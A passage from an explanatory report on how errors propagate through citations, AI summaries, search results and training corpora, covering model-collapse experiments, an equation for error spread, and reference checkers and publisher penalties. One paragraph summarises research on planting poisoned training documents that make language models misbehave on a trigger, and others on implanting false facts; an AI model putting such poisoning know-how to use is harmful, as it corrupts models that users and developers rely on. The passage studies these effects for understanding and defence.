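More text slows the loss. If 200 of 10,000 articles mention the hospital, the chance of losing all 200 in one round is practically zero. Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally likewise found in *Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (2024) that forgetting takes a long time in simple mathematical models when there are many samples.

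Simple language models behave much like the example. In *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?*, Le (2026) started with Darwin's *On the Origin of Species* and trained a chain of models that predict each word from the two before it. After 12 rounds without fresh text, four in five of the rarer words had disappeared. Le also calculated what would happen if each round drew words at random according to their frequency in the previous one. The calculation matched the models to within 3 percentage points in every round.

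A neural network called OPT-125m lost rare words more slowly, keeping 59% of them after ten rounds, compared with the 33% expected from random drawing. Le restarted each round from the same pretrained model, which had learned from a large corpus and could supply words missing from the latest training text.

### Real data as a remedy

Model collapse became widely known through an experiment by Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They trained OPT-125m on Wikipedia articles, had it generate a dataset of the same size, trained the next model on that dataset, and repeated the process. Perplexity, which is lower when a model predicts real text better, began at 34 and rose by 20 to 28 points when they kept none of the original text. Given a passage about medieval church towers, the ninth-generation model produced a list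 of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. When they included a random 10% of the original text in every round, the damage was minor.

In the harsher version of that experiment, generated text replaced all the earlier text, but the web keeps many old pages when new ones appear. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two situations by training small language models on children's stories. The models got steadily worse when each round's output replaced the earlier stories, but did as well as before or better when it was added to them. The extra text alone doesn't explain this, since models trained on an equally large set of purely generated stories still got worse.

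Keeping all the data didn't preserve every detail, however. In the same paper, image models trained on photographs of faces still generated faces of different genders after many rounds, but they no longer seemed to generate faces with glasses.

Smaller amounts of fresh text also help, but less. In Le's experiment with Darwin's book, the models kept 20% of the rarer words with no fresh text, 49% when a tenth of each round's text was fresh, and 86% when half was. They kept all of the rarer words when the text from every earlier round stayed in the corpus.

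Wang, Niu and Li (2026), in *Can Generative Artificial Intelligence Survive Data Contamination?*, proved in February 2026 that training of this kind can eventually approach the truth. Their theorem rests on these assumptions:

- Every round adds new real data from an accurate source, and these make up a fixed share α of what is added.
- The developer keeps all earlier data, both real and generated.
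- With real data alone, the learning method's error would shrink at least as fast as 1/nᵖ, where n is the number of examples and p measures how quickly the method learns.
- The measure of error is convex, meaning that a mixture of two distributions never has a larger error than the average of their separate errors.

After t rounds, the error is then at most a constant times 1/tᵐ, where m is the smaller of p and α. If p and α are equal, there is an extra factor of log t. This bound can shrink very slowly. If p is 0.5, halving the bound takes four times as many rounds with only real data, and 2¹⁰, or 1,024, times as many when a tenth of the new data is real.

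In practice, a little real data may do more than this suggests. Wang and colleagues trained a small language model for 50 rounds with 10% real text, and it kept getting better at predicting real text. They acknowledge that the usual training of language models does not directly satisfy their assumptions. The theorem also leaves out the people and programs that select and edit text before it reaches a corpus.

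Keeping the share of real data fixed matters too. *How Recursive Training Collapses and What Can Be Done About It* proves that training eventually fails if that share is gradually reduced. If generated pages keep multiplying faster than human-written ones, a developer who collects the whole web would unintentionally reduce the share of real data.

Another proposal is to use no real data and have a model discard its least confident outputs. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* gives a proof that this can work. Le tested a related filter, which kept the half of each round's samples that OPT-125m rated most likely. Only 5% of the rare words survived, compared with 57% when a random half was kept. The results don't strictly conflict, because the proof concerns the growth of error and Le counted words. But neither filter would remove a false claim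 that the model was confident about.

### X-ray reports that find nothing wrong

In medicine, the rare cases are often the important ones. In *AI-generated data contamination erodes pathological variability and diagnostic reliability*, He, Xiang and colleagues (2026) studied what happens to them when models train on model output. They trained a model to write chest X-ray reports using real reports, then trained each later generation on the reports written by the previous one. The 9,781 X-rays were real throughout, so every generation still received the visual evidence of disease.

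By the fourth generation, the reports contained only 94 different words, down from 8,186, and almost all the reports were duplicates. The share of reports that stated "no acute findings" despite a serious abnormality rose from 13.3% to 40.3%. The rate of invented findings held steady at around 20%, so the added harm came from omissions, which are hard to notice because the reports were still fluent and about as long as before.

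Some of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile. By the fourth generation, the model supposedly reported a collapsed lung in 95% of X-rays and also classified 95% as normal. Elsewhere, the paper says the model's detection of collapsed lungs fell from 82% to 30%. The overall decline is clear, but the figures for particular conditions are unreliable.

The experiment was also deliberately extreme, since hospitals would not normally discard every report by a human radiologist. He and colleagues therefore tested mixtures, using a text-only model that wrote X-ray reports. With no real reports in the mix, its perplexity on real text rose from about 5 to 212 over four generations. Including 25% real reports prevented most of this rise, with perplexity reaching only 8, but the model's own reports used just 43 different words, fewer than the 62 it used with no real reports. A filter that favoured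 realistic generated reports and unusual real ones raised the number to 93, still far too few to describe the range of chest diseases.

### A model can avoid collapse and still be wrong

A model that avoids collapse stays close to its original data, but those data may be wrong. People may not even have written the data that researchers call "real". GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote the "real" stories in the experiment by Gerstgrasser and colleagues.

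Wang and colleagues make the same point mathematically. If the incoming real data always have the same bias, the models converge on the biased version as fast as they would have converged on the truth with unbiased data. Many papers that cited the 1980 opioid letter repeated that addiction was rare but omitted that the patients were in hospital. A model trained on those papers could learn the unqualified claim even if none of its training data were machine-generated. Adding more papers like them would protect the model from collapse but reinforce the error.

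Average quality reveals little about single facts because each fact contributes so little to the average. If a model answers 9,000 of 10,000 test questions correctly and then learns a false claim that makes it miss one more, its score falls from 90% to 89.99%. Perplexity is even less informative because it measures how well a model predicts text, whether or not the text is true. "Wearing earplugs at night added 25 minutes of sleep" is as easy to predict as the accurate version, and perhaps easier, because it is shorter and simpler.

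Le tracked individual facts in an invented world of 2,000 people, each living in one of 50 cities. Some people moved between training rounds, so a model could be wrong because it had never learned where someone lived or because it still named a city the person had left. In the fastest-changing version, 40% of people moved each round, and 30% of the training text was fresh and accurate. Models that started each round from the same pretrained parameters named a former city for 8% of people, compared with 21% for models that kept the parameters from the previous round. With only fresh text, the figure was at most 3%.

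The models that kept their parameters retained more information in general. When nobody moved, they gave the correct city 65% of the time, compared with 19% for the models that started over. This better retention preserved outdated answers as well as correct ones. The outdated answers had once been true, but a summary error would probably persist in the same way after someone corrected it.

A model can also become more confident as it becomes less accurate. Keisha, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Collapse in LLMs*, repeatedly trained a small model on text that was half real and half generated, and asked it a multiple-choice question about religion in ancient India. The model gave the correct answer a probability of 95% after two rounds, but after eleven it gave a wrong answer a probability of 98%. This was a single question chosen as an illustration, and the model had also been wrong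 before the first round. But accuracy similarly declined across the five school and general-knowledge subjects tested, while the answers still looked well formed.

### How many copies a model needs

A new summary error usually starts on a single page among the billions in a training corpus, and some evidence suggests that one page has little effect on a model. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) found that the more often a fact appeared in the corpus, the more likely the model OLMo was to recall it. In *What Does Loss Optimization Actually Teach, If Anything?* (2026), researchers trained existing models further on new documents. The models learned little or nothing about rarely mentioned subjects, and they soon lost what they did learn.

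But rare errors can still do harm. *LMEnt* (2025) found that models learned some facts that appeared only a few times and forgot some that appeared very often. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) planted documents in training data that made models misbehave when given a trigger. The number of documents needed barely changed as the models and their corpora grew. If false claims work the same way, a larger corpus will not weaken their effect.

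That assumption is very uncertain, because nothing else in the corpus shows the model a different response to a planted trigger, whereas a false claim about a well-known subject appears alongside accurate pages on the same subject.

Studies of invented facts are more relevant to the question. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) cites 2025 work by Wang and colleagues, who found that training on generated documents about fictional facts made models believe those facts, and that this worked at least as well on more capable models. In *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026), small models learned made-up facts quickly over the first exposures and then levelled off. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) found a similar curve in a mid-sized model, which still believed only a minority of the false facts at the highest level of repetition tested.

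There is therefore no fixed number of copies at which a model learns a claim. In *Rewriting History* (2025), adding documents relevant to a fact made a model more likely to learn it but did not guarantee that it would, and removing them did not always stop the model from learning it. One possible reason is that a model can infer a fact from related documents even if none of them states it.

The effect of errors also depends on whether they agree with one another. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) trained models on contradictory answers to the same questions. When the wrong answers were random, a model with 86 million parameters favoured the correct ones 59% of the time, although smaller models did no better than chance. In larger models, the preference for correct answers disappeared when the errors followed a learnable pattern. Even then, the correct answer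 remained more likely than the wrong answer that fit the pattern.

If 50 websites each misread the earplug study in their own way, a model's training data would contain 50 weak, conflicting claims, but if they all copied one summary, it would contain the same claim 50 times. Whether the model learned the error would also depend on how many pages had the correct version. Nearly all references to the 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless were correct, so a model trained on them would probably learn the right page number despite the copied misprints. A model trained on papers citing the opioid letter would be less likely to learn that the letter was about hospital patients, because most of those papers left that out.

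This may be why the nonsense phrase survived in GPT-3. Few pages would have corrected it, because few people knew it existed. Nobody has counted the copies in the corpus, and the prompts from the original papers made the phrase unusually easy to recall, so this case doesn't provide a number either.

### Text rewritten for training

Developers add some generated text to training corpora on purpose. They have models rewrite web pages, for example as clearer prose or as questions and answers, so a new model can learn from several versions of the same information, but each rewrite can introduce a summary error.

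The kind of error matters more here than the number of errors. Suppose a developer has a model rewrite the earplug study ten times, and each rewrite has a 1% chance of changing the 25 minutes. There is about a 10% chance that at least one version will be wrong, but the others will usually contradict it. If the model tends to leave out the hospital, most of the ten versions may omit it, and the new model will be trained on a consistent error. Peters and Chin-Yee found that several models had this kind of tendency when summarizing medical research.

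Their results can't be used to estimate how many errors rewriting introduces, because summaries, unlike rewrites, have to leave things out. The collapse experiments don't provide an estimate either, because they tested models trained on generated text and didn't check rewritten passages against their originals. Wang and colleagues leave the deliberate use of generated text to future work. *Alignment midtraining for animals* cites a finding by Kang and colleagues that text from better models often led to worse training results, but that finding concerns the text's usefulness for training rather than its accuracy.

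Developers are well placed to measure these errors because they have both the original page and the rewritten one. They could split a sample of the rewrites into atomic claims and compare each claim with the original, as Xu and colleagues did with Google's answers. They would also need to compare the original's claims with the rewrite to find missing qualifiers.

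## What the cases share, as a model of spread

In each of the seven cases, later writers, readers or programs accepted an error because they had no sign that anything was wrong. The cases differ in how the error arose, how it spread and whether anyone caught it.

| Case | Origin of the error | Route | What researchers counted | What stopped it or failed to |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copied misprints | An author's typing slip | Reference lists | 196 wrong references with 45 distinct misprints | Looking up the original, which at least half of authors probably did not do |
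| Distorted medical claims | Authors who dropped a qualifier or ignored contrary data | Citations, often of reviews | 220,553 supporting paths for one belief | Papers with contrary data, which few authors cited |
| Machine summaries | A model that broadened or misread its source | Straight to readers | 11.0% of claims in Google's overviews lacked support | Links to the sources, which few readers open |
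| Bixonimania | Researchers who invented a disease | Search assistants, then a journal | Chatbot answers and one citation | A retraction after sixteen months |
| Nonexistent references | Probably language models, sometimes authors | Reference lists and stub records | An estimated 146,932 in 2025 | Journals, which removed about 15% of those in preprints |
| Articles returning through search | Model-written pages, or false versions that researchers planted | Search results | Generated pages took about 80% of the top ten places | Rankers kept out most crude fakes, but editing earlier articles rarely helped |
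| Nonsense phrase | A scanning error and, separately, a probable mistranslation | Probably a web archive, then training | 22 papers | Corrections to some papers, though later models still produced the phrase |

### Copied errors and repeated inventions

Checking the source would have helped more in some cases than in others. An author who looked up the 1973 physics paper would have found the right page number, but one who looked up the bixonimania preprint would have found an abstract that described the disease as real. Someone who searches for a nonexistent paper finds either nothing or a stub record that seems to confirm that the paper exists.

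The cases also differ in whether anyone had to copy the error. The chatbots that brought up bixonimania unprompted had almost certainly taken the name from the team's posts. Unsupported claims in a machine summary are mostly new errors, not copied ones. Nobody knows how much the nonexistent references and the nonsense phrase spread by copying, and how much they recurred because the same model made the same error again.

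Suppose 50 websites publish the same wrong sentence about the earplug study. One site may have made the error and the other 49 copied it, or all 50 may have given the study to the same model, which made the same error each time. Either way, the 50 texts contain one distinct error, so the misprint method would estimate that about 2% of the sites used the study itself. In the second case, the true figure is 100%.

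### Extending the misprint equation

The misprint equation gives the long-run share of items that are wrong, w, from the rate of fresh errors, M, and the share checked against the source, R. The newer cases suggest adding two factors to it: someone may screen a text before publication, and a search engine may favour some texts over others. The extended equation is an illustration rather than an estimate, because nobody has measured all its quantities for any one kind of error, and a value from one case may not hold in another.

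If M = 2%, Simkin and Roychowdhury's original equation gives w = 2.5% when 80% of writers check the source, 9.3% when 20% do, and 29% when only 5% do.

An M of 2% is about twice the rate for the 1973 paper, but it is probably too low for claims. Baethge and Jergas note that earlier reviews found errors in between one in seven and one in four medical quotations. Those figures are closer to measures of w, however, and M can't be calculated from w without R. Their own estimate of 16.9% would fit an M of 3.9% if R is 0.2, or 9.2% if R is 0.5. Writers who seldom make errors but mostly copy can produce the same share of wrong statements as writers who make more errors but check more often.

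### Screening before publication

A screen with rate s lets through a share 1 − s of errors, whether fresh or copied. The steady state becomes

w = (1 − s)[M + (1 − M)(1 − R)w]

and collecting the terms in w gives

**w = (1 − s)M / (1 − (1 − s)(1 − R)(1 − M))**

Zhao and colleagues found that 85.3% of nonexistent references in preprints remained in the journal version, so s is 14.7%. With R at 0.2, this weak screen lowers w from 9.3% to about 5.2%. It removes nearly half the errors because a copied error has to pass it again in every new text. In a chain of five papers, each copying from the one before, an error has a 45% chance of passing all five screens (0.853⁵).

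That calculation assumes that an error which passes once can still be caught later. Suppose instead that every editor notices the same 14.7% of errors and no editor notices the rest. The screen then stops the noticeable errors at their first appearance and does nothing afterwards, so w falls only to about 8%. A screen can also weaken as an error is repeated, because an editor who looks up a nonexistent paper after ten others have cited it is more likely to find a stub record, and may accept it.

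A second checker adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose one model accepts 10% of false claims and another accepts 5%. If their errors are independent, 0.5% of false claims get past both, but if the first model also makes every error the second makes, 5% do. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, measured this overlap in 15 open models by reading verdicts from the models' internal activity. Errors were less correlated between models from different families (0.26) than between models from the same family (0.36). Yet 8.9% of false claims still got past both models in mixed pairs, compared with 9.8% in same-family pairs. With another way of reading the verdicts, the mixed pairs did slightly worse.

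The journal figure may also be too high for errors that are harder to check, such as missing qualifiers, and for fields outside science. Zhao and colleagues argue that science is better equipped to catch invented material than journalism, law or government, which lack a comparable index of what is real.

### When errors are easier to find

So far, the next writer has come across texts at random. The exposure weight, b, drops that assumption. If b is 2, a wrong text is twice as likely to be shown as a correct one. With ten wrong texts among 100, the wrong ones count as 20 and the correct ones as 90, so the next writer meets an error with probability 20/110, or 18%. In general the probability is

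bw / (1 + (b − 1)w)

Putting this in place of w on the right-hand side of the screening equation gives the full model:

w = (1 − s)[M + (1 − M)(1 − R) × bw / (1 + (b − 1)w)]

While errors are rare, the next writer meets one with a probability of about bw and copies it without checking with probability 1 − R. If there is no screening and b(1 − R) is greater than 1, copying alone produces errors at a higher rate than their current share, so the share grows. For small M, errors therefore stay rare only if

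**R > 1 − 1/b**

When b is 2, more than half of writers have to check the source. A screen that catches 14.7% of errors lowers the requirement to about 41%. The table gives the long-run share that is wrong for M = 2%.

| Source-checking share (R) | b = 1, no screen | b = 1, s = 14.7% | b = 2, no screen | b = 2, s = 14.7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 29% | 8.3% | 90% | 63% |
| 20% | 9.3% | 5.2% | 62% | 40% |
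| 60% | 3.3% | 2.6% | 7.4% | 4.7% |
| 80% | 2.5% | 2.0% | 3.2% | 2.5% |

How much it helps to make fewer fresh errors depends on which side of the threshold we are on. Suppose better models cut M from 2% to 0.1%. With b at 2 and no screen, w falls from 7.4% to 0.5% if 60% of writers check the source, but only from 62% to 60% if 20% do. When only 20% check, copying keeps errors in circulation once there are a few to copy.

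These are long-run values, and the share of errors can approach them slowly. When R is 0.2 and b is 2, a very small share grows about fourfold each time the number of texts grows tenfold. A share of 0.1% among the first thousand texts would be only about 0.4% among the first ten thousand.

### What the search experiment implies about exposure

The search experiment by Yu and colleagues comes closest to measuring an exposure weight. When generated pages made up two-thirds of the pool (odds of 2 to 1), they filled about 80% of the top ten places (odds of 4 to 1), so their weight was about 2. In other rounds the weight ranged from 1.5 to 3.2, depending on the ranker and the number of generated pages.

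This weight applies to generated pages, not false ones, and the generated pages were correct more often than the originals. If the rankers favoured generated pages but ignored accuracy, pages not counted as correct would have made up 38% of the whole pool and 36% of the top ten. Their exposure weight would be about 0.9, so the preference for generated text would have slightly helped the correct answers.

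The deliberately false pages did even worse. Their weight was between 0.1 and 0.3 with the keyword formula BM25 and almost zero with the language model as ranker, though these pages were crude fakes.

An accidental summary error falls between these tests. Suppose 40% of generated pages leave out a qualifier, compared with 20% of the originals, and the ranker prefers generated pages two to one. When two-thirds of pages are generated, the weight for pages without the qualifier is only about 1.1. It would reach 2 only if nearly all the generated pages were wrong and nearly all the originals right. The columns for b = 2 therefore show what a strong preference for errors would do, and the experiment gives no reason to think search engines have one.

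People who choose what to cite may have stronger preferences. In Greenberg's network, each paper that supported the amyloid belief received more than 20 times as many citations as each paper that weakened it. With a weight of 20, more than 95% of writers would have to check the source. But a supportive paper is not the same as a wrong statement, and the source may be one-sided.

### Published models of spread

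Nobody appears to have published an epidemic model of citation errors that includes both fresh errors and source checking. *A SIR epidemic model for citation dynamics* (2020) applies SIR, the standard model of infectious disease, to well-cited physics papers. SIR divides a population into people who can still catch a disease, people who are spreading it and people who have stopped spreading it. The paper tracks how often authors cite a work, not whether they cite it correctly.

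A closer match comes from economics. Bos and Bosi (2026), in *AI Contagion in Social Networks*, model how far people's beliefs are from the truth as information passes between people and AI systems. When the AI's own error is constant, the distortion stays bounded only if

α(1 − δ)(1 − μ) < 1

Here α is the amplification from repetition and ranking, δ is the share of distortion removed by verification or forgetting, and μ is the share of information that people get from AI. Apart from μ, the condition has the same form as b(1 − R) < 1. Above the threshold, the distortion in the equation grows without limit because the equation is an approximation for beliefs close to the truth. The share that is wrong levels off because it can't exceed 100%.

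Bos and Bosi then let the AI retrain on what people believe. Distortion now dies out only if

(1 − δ)[α(1 − μ) + μ(1 − κ)] < 1

where κ is the share of the AI's error that a filter removes before people see it. With made-up values of α = 1.5, δ = 0.2 and μ = 0.3, the quantity in the earlier condition is 0.84, which is safe. Retraining without a filter raises it to 1.08, and a filter has to remove more than a third of the AI's error to bring it back below 1. The share of old data that developers keep at each retraining doesn't appear in the condition. It affects how fast distortion grows or shrinks, but not which of the two happens.

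*Epidemiology of Model Collapse* (Wang, 2026) treats training corpora and AI models as two populations that infect each other. The infection spreads if its reproduction number is above 1, and Wang gets 1.10, 2.62 and 6.63 in three scenarios. But a corpus counts as infected when it contains enough machine-written text to measurably lower a model's quality, whether or not its claims are true. Some inputs are also rough guesses. For example, Wang calculates the rate at which developers clean their data by assuming that detectors find 85% of generated text and that about 12% of platforms use them. Wang describes the scenarios as illustrative, and they are not evidence that false claims have passed the threshold for spreading.

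An infected person, corpus or model can recover in these epidemic models, but a wrong reference in the misprint model stays wrong permanently. *The Dynamics of Retraction in Epistemic Networks*, by LaCroix, Geil and O'Connor, is mainly about recovery. In its simulations, a false finding passes to anyone who has not heard it, but news of its retraction passes only to people who already believe it, since others have no reason to care. Nobody makes a new error or checks the source. If people keep sharing what they know indefinitely, the false belief eventually disappears. If they lose interest, it can survive even though everyone who hears of the retraction accepts it. A late retraction sometimes works better than an early one, because more people have a reason to pass it on.

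That result implies that widely known findings should be easier to retract. *Are Widely Known Findings Easier to Retract?* (Memon, West and O'Connor, 2025) compared 5,256 retracted papers with similar papers that had not been retracted. Papers with more citations before retraction lost more afterwards, partly because papers with few citations have few to lose. Proportional losses mostly followed the same pattern, but papers with 9 to 30 earlier citations did not differ significantly from those with more. The evidence supports the prediction, though not strongly, and citations are only a proxy for belief.

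### What the model leaves out

The extended model leaves out competition between correct and wrong texts. Real writers may see both versions and choose between them, as a language model did when it rejected the claim that Bill Clinton was the 43rd president. But a competing account can help only if someone publishes it. *Publication bias and the canonization of false facts* (Nissen, Magidson and colleagues, 2016) models a community that tests a claim until it accepts or rejects it. In one example, tests support a false claim 20% of the time and a true one 60% of the time, and journals publish every positive result but only a tenth of the negative ones. About 71% of the published tests of a false claim then support it, and the community will probably accept it as fact. By the same equations, belief in the false claim would tend to fall if journals published more than about 40% of negative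 results.

Some errors are also more appealing than others, and an average exposure weight can hide the difference. Suppose a tenth of errors have a weight of 3 because they make good headlines, and the rest have a weight of 0.8, so the average is about 1. If half of writers check the source, an error of average weight is below the threshold (1 × 0.5 = 0.5), but the headline errors are above it (3 × 0.5 = 1.5) and will spread. Simkin and Roychowdhury made a similar adjustment in a later model of how papers gain citations, giving each paper a "fitness" that affects how readily others cite it.

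The model of spread treats fresh errors as independent, which is a poor assumption for language models. An M of 2% could mean that a language model has a 2% chance of misreading a paper each time it summarizes one, or that it misreads the same 2% of papers every time. In the first case, someone who compares several summaries of a paper can usually spot an error because the other summaries disagree with it. In the second, the summaries of a misread paper all agree, and asking the language model to check the source again doesn't help.

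Using different models may not help either. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information connects the two. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that missed a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. On 98.4% of questions, at least one of the 15 models was right, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

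This model of spread leaves out a delay caused by training. Suppose the share of writers who check sources rises from 20% to 60% just after a language model's training data ends. With b at 1 and no screen, w should fall from 9.3% to 3.3%. But if writers who don't check get 30% of their information from that language model, and it keeps repeating the error at the old rate, w falls only to 4.3% and stays there until the company retrains or replaces the language model.

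Finally, not everyone who meets an error believes it or passes it on, and simple epidemic models don't account for doubt. *Integrating Persuasion Theory into the Epidemiological Modelling of Health Misinformation Spread* (2026) criticizes these models for predicting that nearly everyone will be exposed once the reproduction number is above 1. That criticism is too strong near the threshold, since the standard model reaches only about 58% of people at a reproduction number of 1.5.

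*Generative AI and Digital Ecosystem Resilience* (2026) describes a model variant with a separate group of sceptics, who encounter a claim and decide not to spread it. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), simulated agents can accept a claim, reject it or remain uncertain. Those who accept it may publish articles that stay online after the original fabricators stop posting.

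Silent sceptics would lower the exposure weight. If search results show an error twice as often as the correct version, but half the writers who see the error discard it and write nothing, the effective weight is 1 instead of 2. Sceptics who dispute the error in print are harder to include in the model, because they also repeat it.

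## Which interventions interrupt the spread

People could try to change four quantities in the model of spread: the rate of fresh errors (M), the share of writers who check the source (R), the share of errors that screening catches before publication (s), and the exposure weight (b). They can also correct errors after publication or remove them from training data. Most of the evidence concerns references, which are easier to check than summaries.

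### Models that output only identifiers

A language model can't invent a reference if it never writes one. Tay describes a design for academic search tools that works this way:

1. The tool searches a database of papers and gives each result an identifier, such as R1 or R2.
2. The model writes an answer and marks each claim with an identifier, without writing any authors or titles.
3. An ordinary program checks that every identifier belongs to one of the results. If one doesn't, the program rejects the answer and the model tries again.
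4. The program replaces each identifier with the reference stored in the database.

If the earplug study is R3, the model might write "Hospital patients who wore earplugs slept 25 minutes longer [R3]", and the program would fill in the reference. If the model wrote [R9] when there were only five results, the program would reject the answer. But it would accept "Wearing earplugs at night added 25 minutes of sleep [R3]", because it checks only the identifier.

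Tay ran an automatic checker on 100 references from Consensus and Undermind, two academic search tools that appear to use a similar design. The checker flagged seven as suspicious, but all seven were real papers. This is weak evidence on its own, because at arXiv's estimated August 2025 rate of 0.39% nonexistent references, a sample of 100 would contain none 68% of the time. The design is a better reason for confidence, since an invented paper can get through only if the database already contains it. An invented disease can still get through if real documents describe it, as the bixonimania preprints did.

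The program in step 3 is essential. Schott, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *AI Overviews in Academic Search*, told two models to summarize the top five results for each of ten searches, cite each result by its identifier, and add nothing that was not in the records. Llama 4 Scout gave wrong or invented identifiers four times. A program could have caught any identifier that didn't match one of the five results, but not the main errors of GPT-4o mini, which added unsupported details and guessed at how studies related to the search. Raters judged only five of GPT-4o mini's summaries and two of Llama's fully correct. Newer models may do better, but telling these two to cite identifiers did not make them describe the studies accurately.

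### Correcting references that a model has written

Another approach is to let the model write the reference and then correct it. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, researchers gave three models with web search the titles and authors of 931 real papers and asked for full references. Only 50.9% of the references were completely correct. The most common fault was a missing detail, such as an issue number.

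A program then fetched a record of each paper from a bibliographic service, and the model revised its reference to match. This raised the share of completely correct references to 78.3% and made the reference worse in only 0.8% of cases. When the model had to search and revise in a single step, it made the reference worse in 4.8% of cases.

Part of the improvement comes from the test's design, because the program that fetched the records had also supplied much of the answer key. All 931 papers were real, so the result shows a drop in miscitations but not in references to nonexistent papers. A strict search for a nonexistent paper would find nothing, which is a useful warning. A looser search might return a real paper with a similar title, which the model could then cite for a claim the paper doesn't support.

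### How often reference checkers are wrong

Authors, reviewers and editors can use software that looks up references in databases. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five such tools on 104 references that they had checked by hand. Of these references, 33 had problems, from wrong DOIs to works that nobody could find.

| Tool | Problem references caught (of 33) | Correct references flagged (of 71) |
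|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

The references came from only three documents, so the ranking could easily change. HalRef, for example, is designed for papers in the format of one group of conferences. But every tool flagged more than a quarter of the correct references, and two flagged more than half.

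*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) reports a larger test in which more than half of the references had errors. The checkers flagged between 4% and 70% of the correct references. Letting GPT-5.1 search databases raised the share of faulty references it caught from 84% to 97%, but also raised false alarms from 41% to 48%. Database search more than tripled false alarms for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The models tended to flag a reference as soon as they failed to find it in one database, although any single database is missing many real papers.

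A two-stage checker did much better. A program with fixed rules settled the clear cases and passed the uncertain ones to Claude Sonnet 4.6, which could look them up. Together they caught 99% of faulty references and wrongly flagged 3.7% of correct ones. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger had developed the program alongside the test, so they treat this result as an upper limit.

Even 3.7% is a lot when nonexistent references are rare. At arXiv's rate of 0.39%, 10,000 references would include 39 nonexistent ones and 9,961 real ones. The table applies the rates from the test to those 10,000.

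| Checker | Nonexistent references caught | Real references flagged | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage checker | 39 | 369 | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19 | 498 | 3.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 35 | 1,534 | 2.3% |
| GPT-5.1 with database searches | 38 | 4,761 | 0.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 36 | 6,993 | 0.5% |

With the two-stage checker, an editor would have to check about ten flags to find one nonexistent reference. If false alarms were independent, a paper with 50 real references would have an 85% chance of at least one flag. The false-alarm rate would have to fall below 0.4% for half of all flags to be right.

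These models all have newer versions, and some commercial tools already flag far fewer references. In *The growing problem of hallucinated citations*, Naddaf and Quill (2026) report that the company GPTZero screened more than 700,000 references in papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and flagged 9,000. Even if every flag were a false alarm, the false-alarm rate would be only about 1.3%. The figures don't show how many nonexistent references it missed.

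Checking only the most suspicious papers also reduces wasted effort. For *Nature*, Naddaf and Quill had the company Grounded AI score more than 4,000 publications from 2025 by how suspicious their references looked. Journalists then checked the top 100 by hand. They found at least one reference to an apparently nonexistent work in 65 of them and only real works in 22, and could not settle the other 13. This method is efficient but leaves errors in unchecked papers, and the software had rated a few hundred more publications as having some risk of invented references.

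### Penalties and submission rules

Software that checks for nonexistent references raises false alarms, so conferences have people confirm what it flags. ICLR describes a "significant false positive rate" in its 2026 screening. For example, the software flagged references to real papers when authors had translated the foreign-language titles into English. At least three people reviewed each flagged submission, and the conference rejected those with confirmed nonexistent references and let authors appeal.

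The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) found nonexistent references in more than 100 papers it had already accepted for its 2026 conference. It rejected the papers and later required them to be resubmitted in the normal way. Reviewers had caught many other such papers earlier but missed these.

EMNLP, another language-processing conference, adopted a harsher rule for 2026. According to GPTZero, which supplies its checker, one unverifiable reference can get a paper rejected and all its authors barred for that year and the next. This standard is risky because a checker may fail to find a real book that exists only in print. Senior members of the programme committee review flagged references before any penalty, which should protect most authors.

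In May 2026 arXiv announced a one-year ban for authors whose submissions contain "incontrovertible evidence" that they did not check a model's output, 404 Media reports. Nonexistent references count as evidence. The ban usually applies to every co-author who agreed to the submission, and after it ends, some authors' submissions must already have passed peer review, according to CERN Courier (2026).

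Publishers' policies are less uniform. Naddaf and Quill report that Springer Nature withdraws submissions with invented references, while Sage and Taylor & Francis may ask for a revision if the errors don't affect the conclusions. For published papers, ALPSP's *Citation manipulation is on the rise* describes 2025 guidance from the Committee on Publication Ethics that makes citation manipulation a ground for retraction. If translation software garbled an honest author's reference, that isn't manipulation, and Springer Nature corrects the paper if the rest is reliable. A blog post, *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026), raises the question of what one invented reference shows about the quality of the rest of a paper.

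A penalty could lead more authors to check their sources, because an author who risks a year's ban has a good reason to look up every reference. But to avoid the ban, the author only has to confirm that each cited paper exists, which takes less time than reading it. Authors could also run a checker before submitting and fix only what it flags, leaving the errors it misses.

It is too early to tell whether the penalties work. Research integrity experts in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content 'welcome but unenforceable'* (2026) doubt that arXiv can police its rule at scale. Wang and colleagues surveyed AI in scientific publishing and found much better evidence of institutions adopting new rules than of how authors respond to them.

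Screening gets harder as submissions grow. Boboris (2026) reports in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that arXiv received 40,363 submissions in September 2026, about twice as many as two years earlier. From 1 October, arXiv limited each author to two new submissions a month. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) puts the October total at 42,000, but October has an extra day, so the daily average barely changed. We can't tell from one month how many submissions there would have been without the limit.

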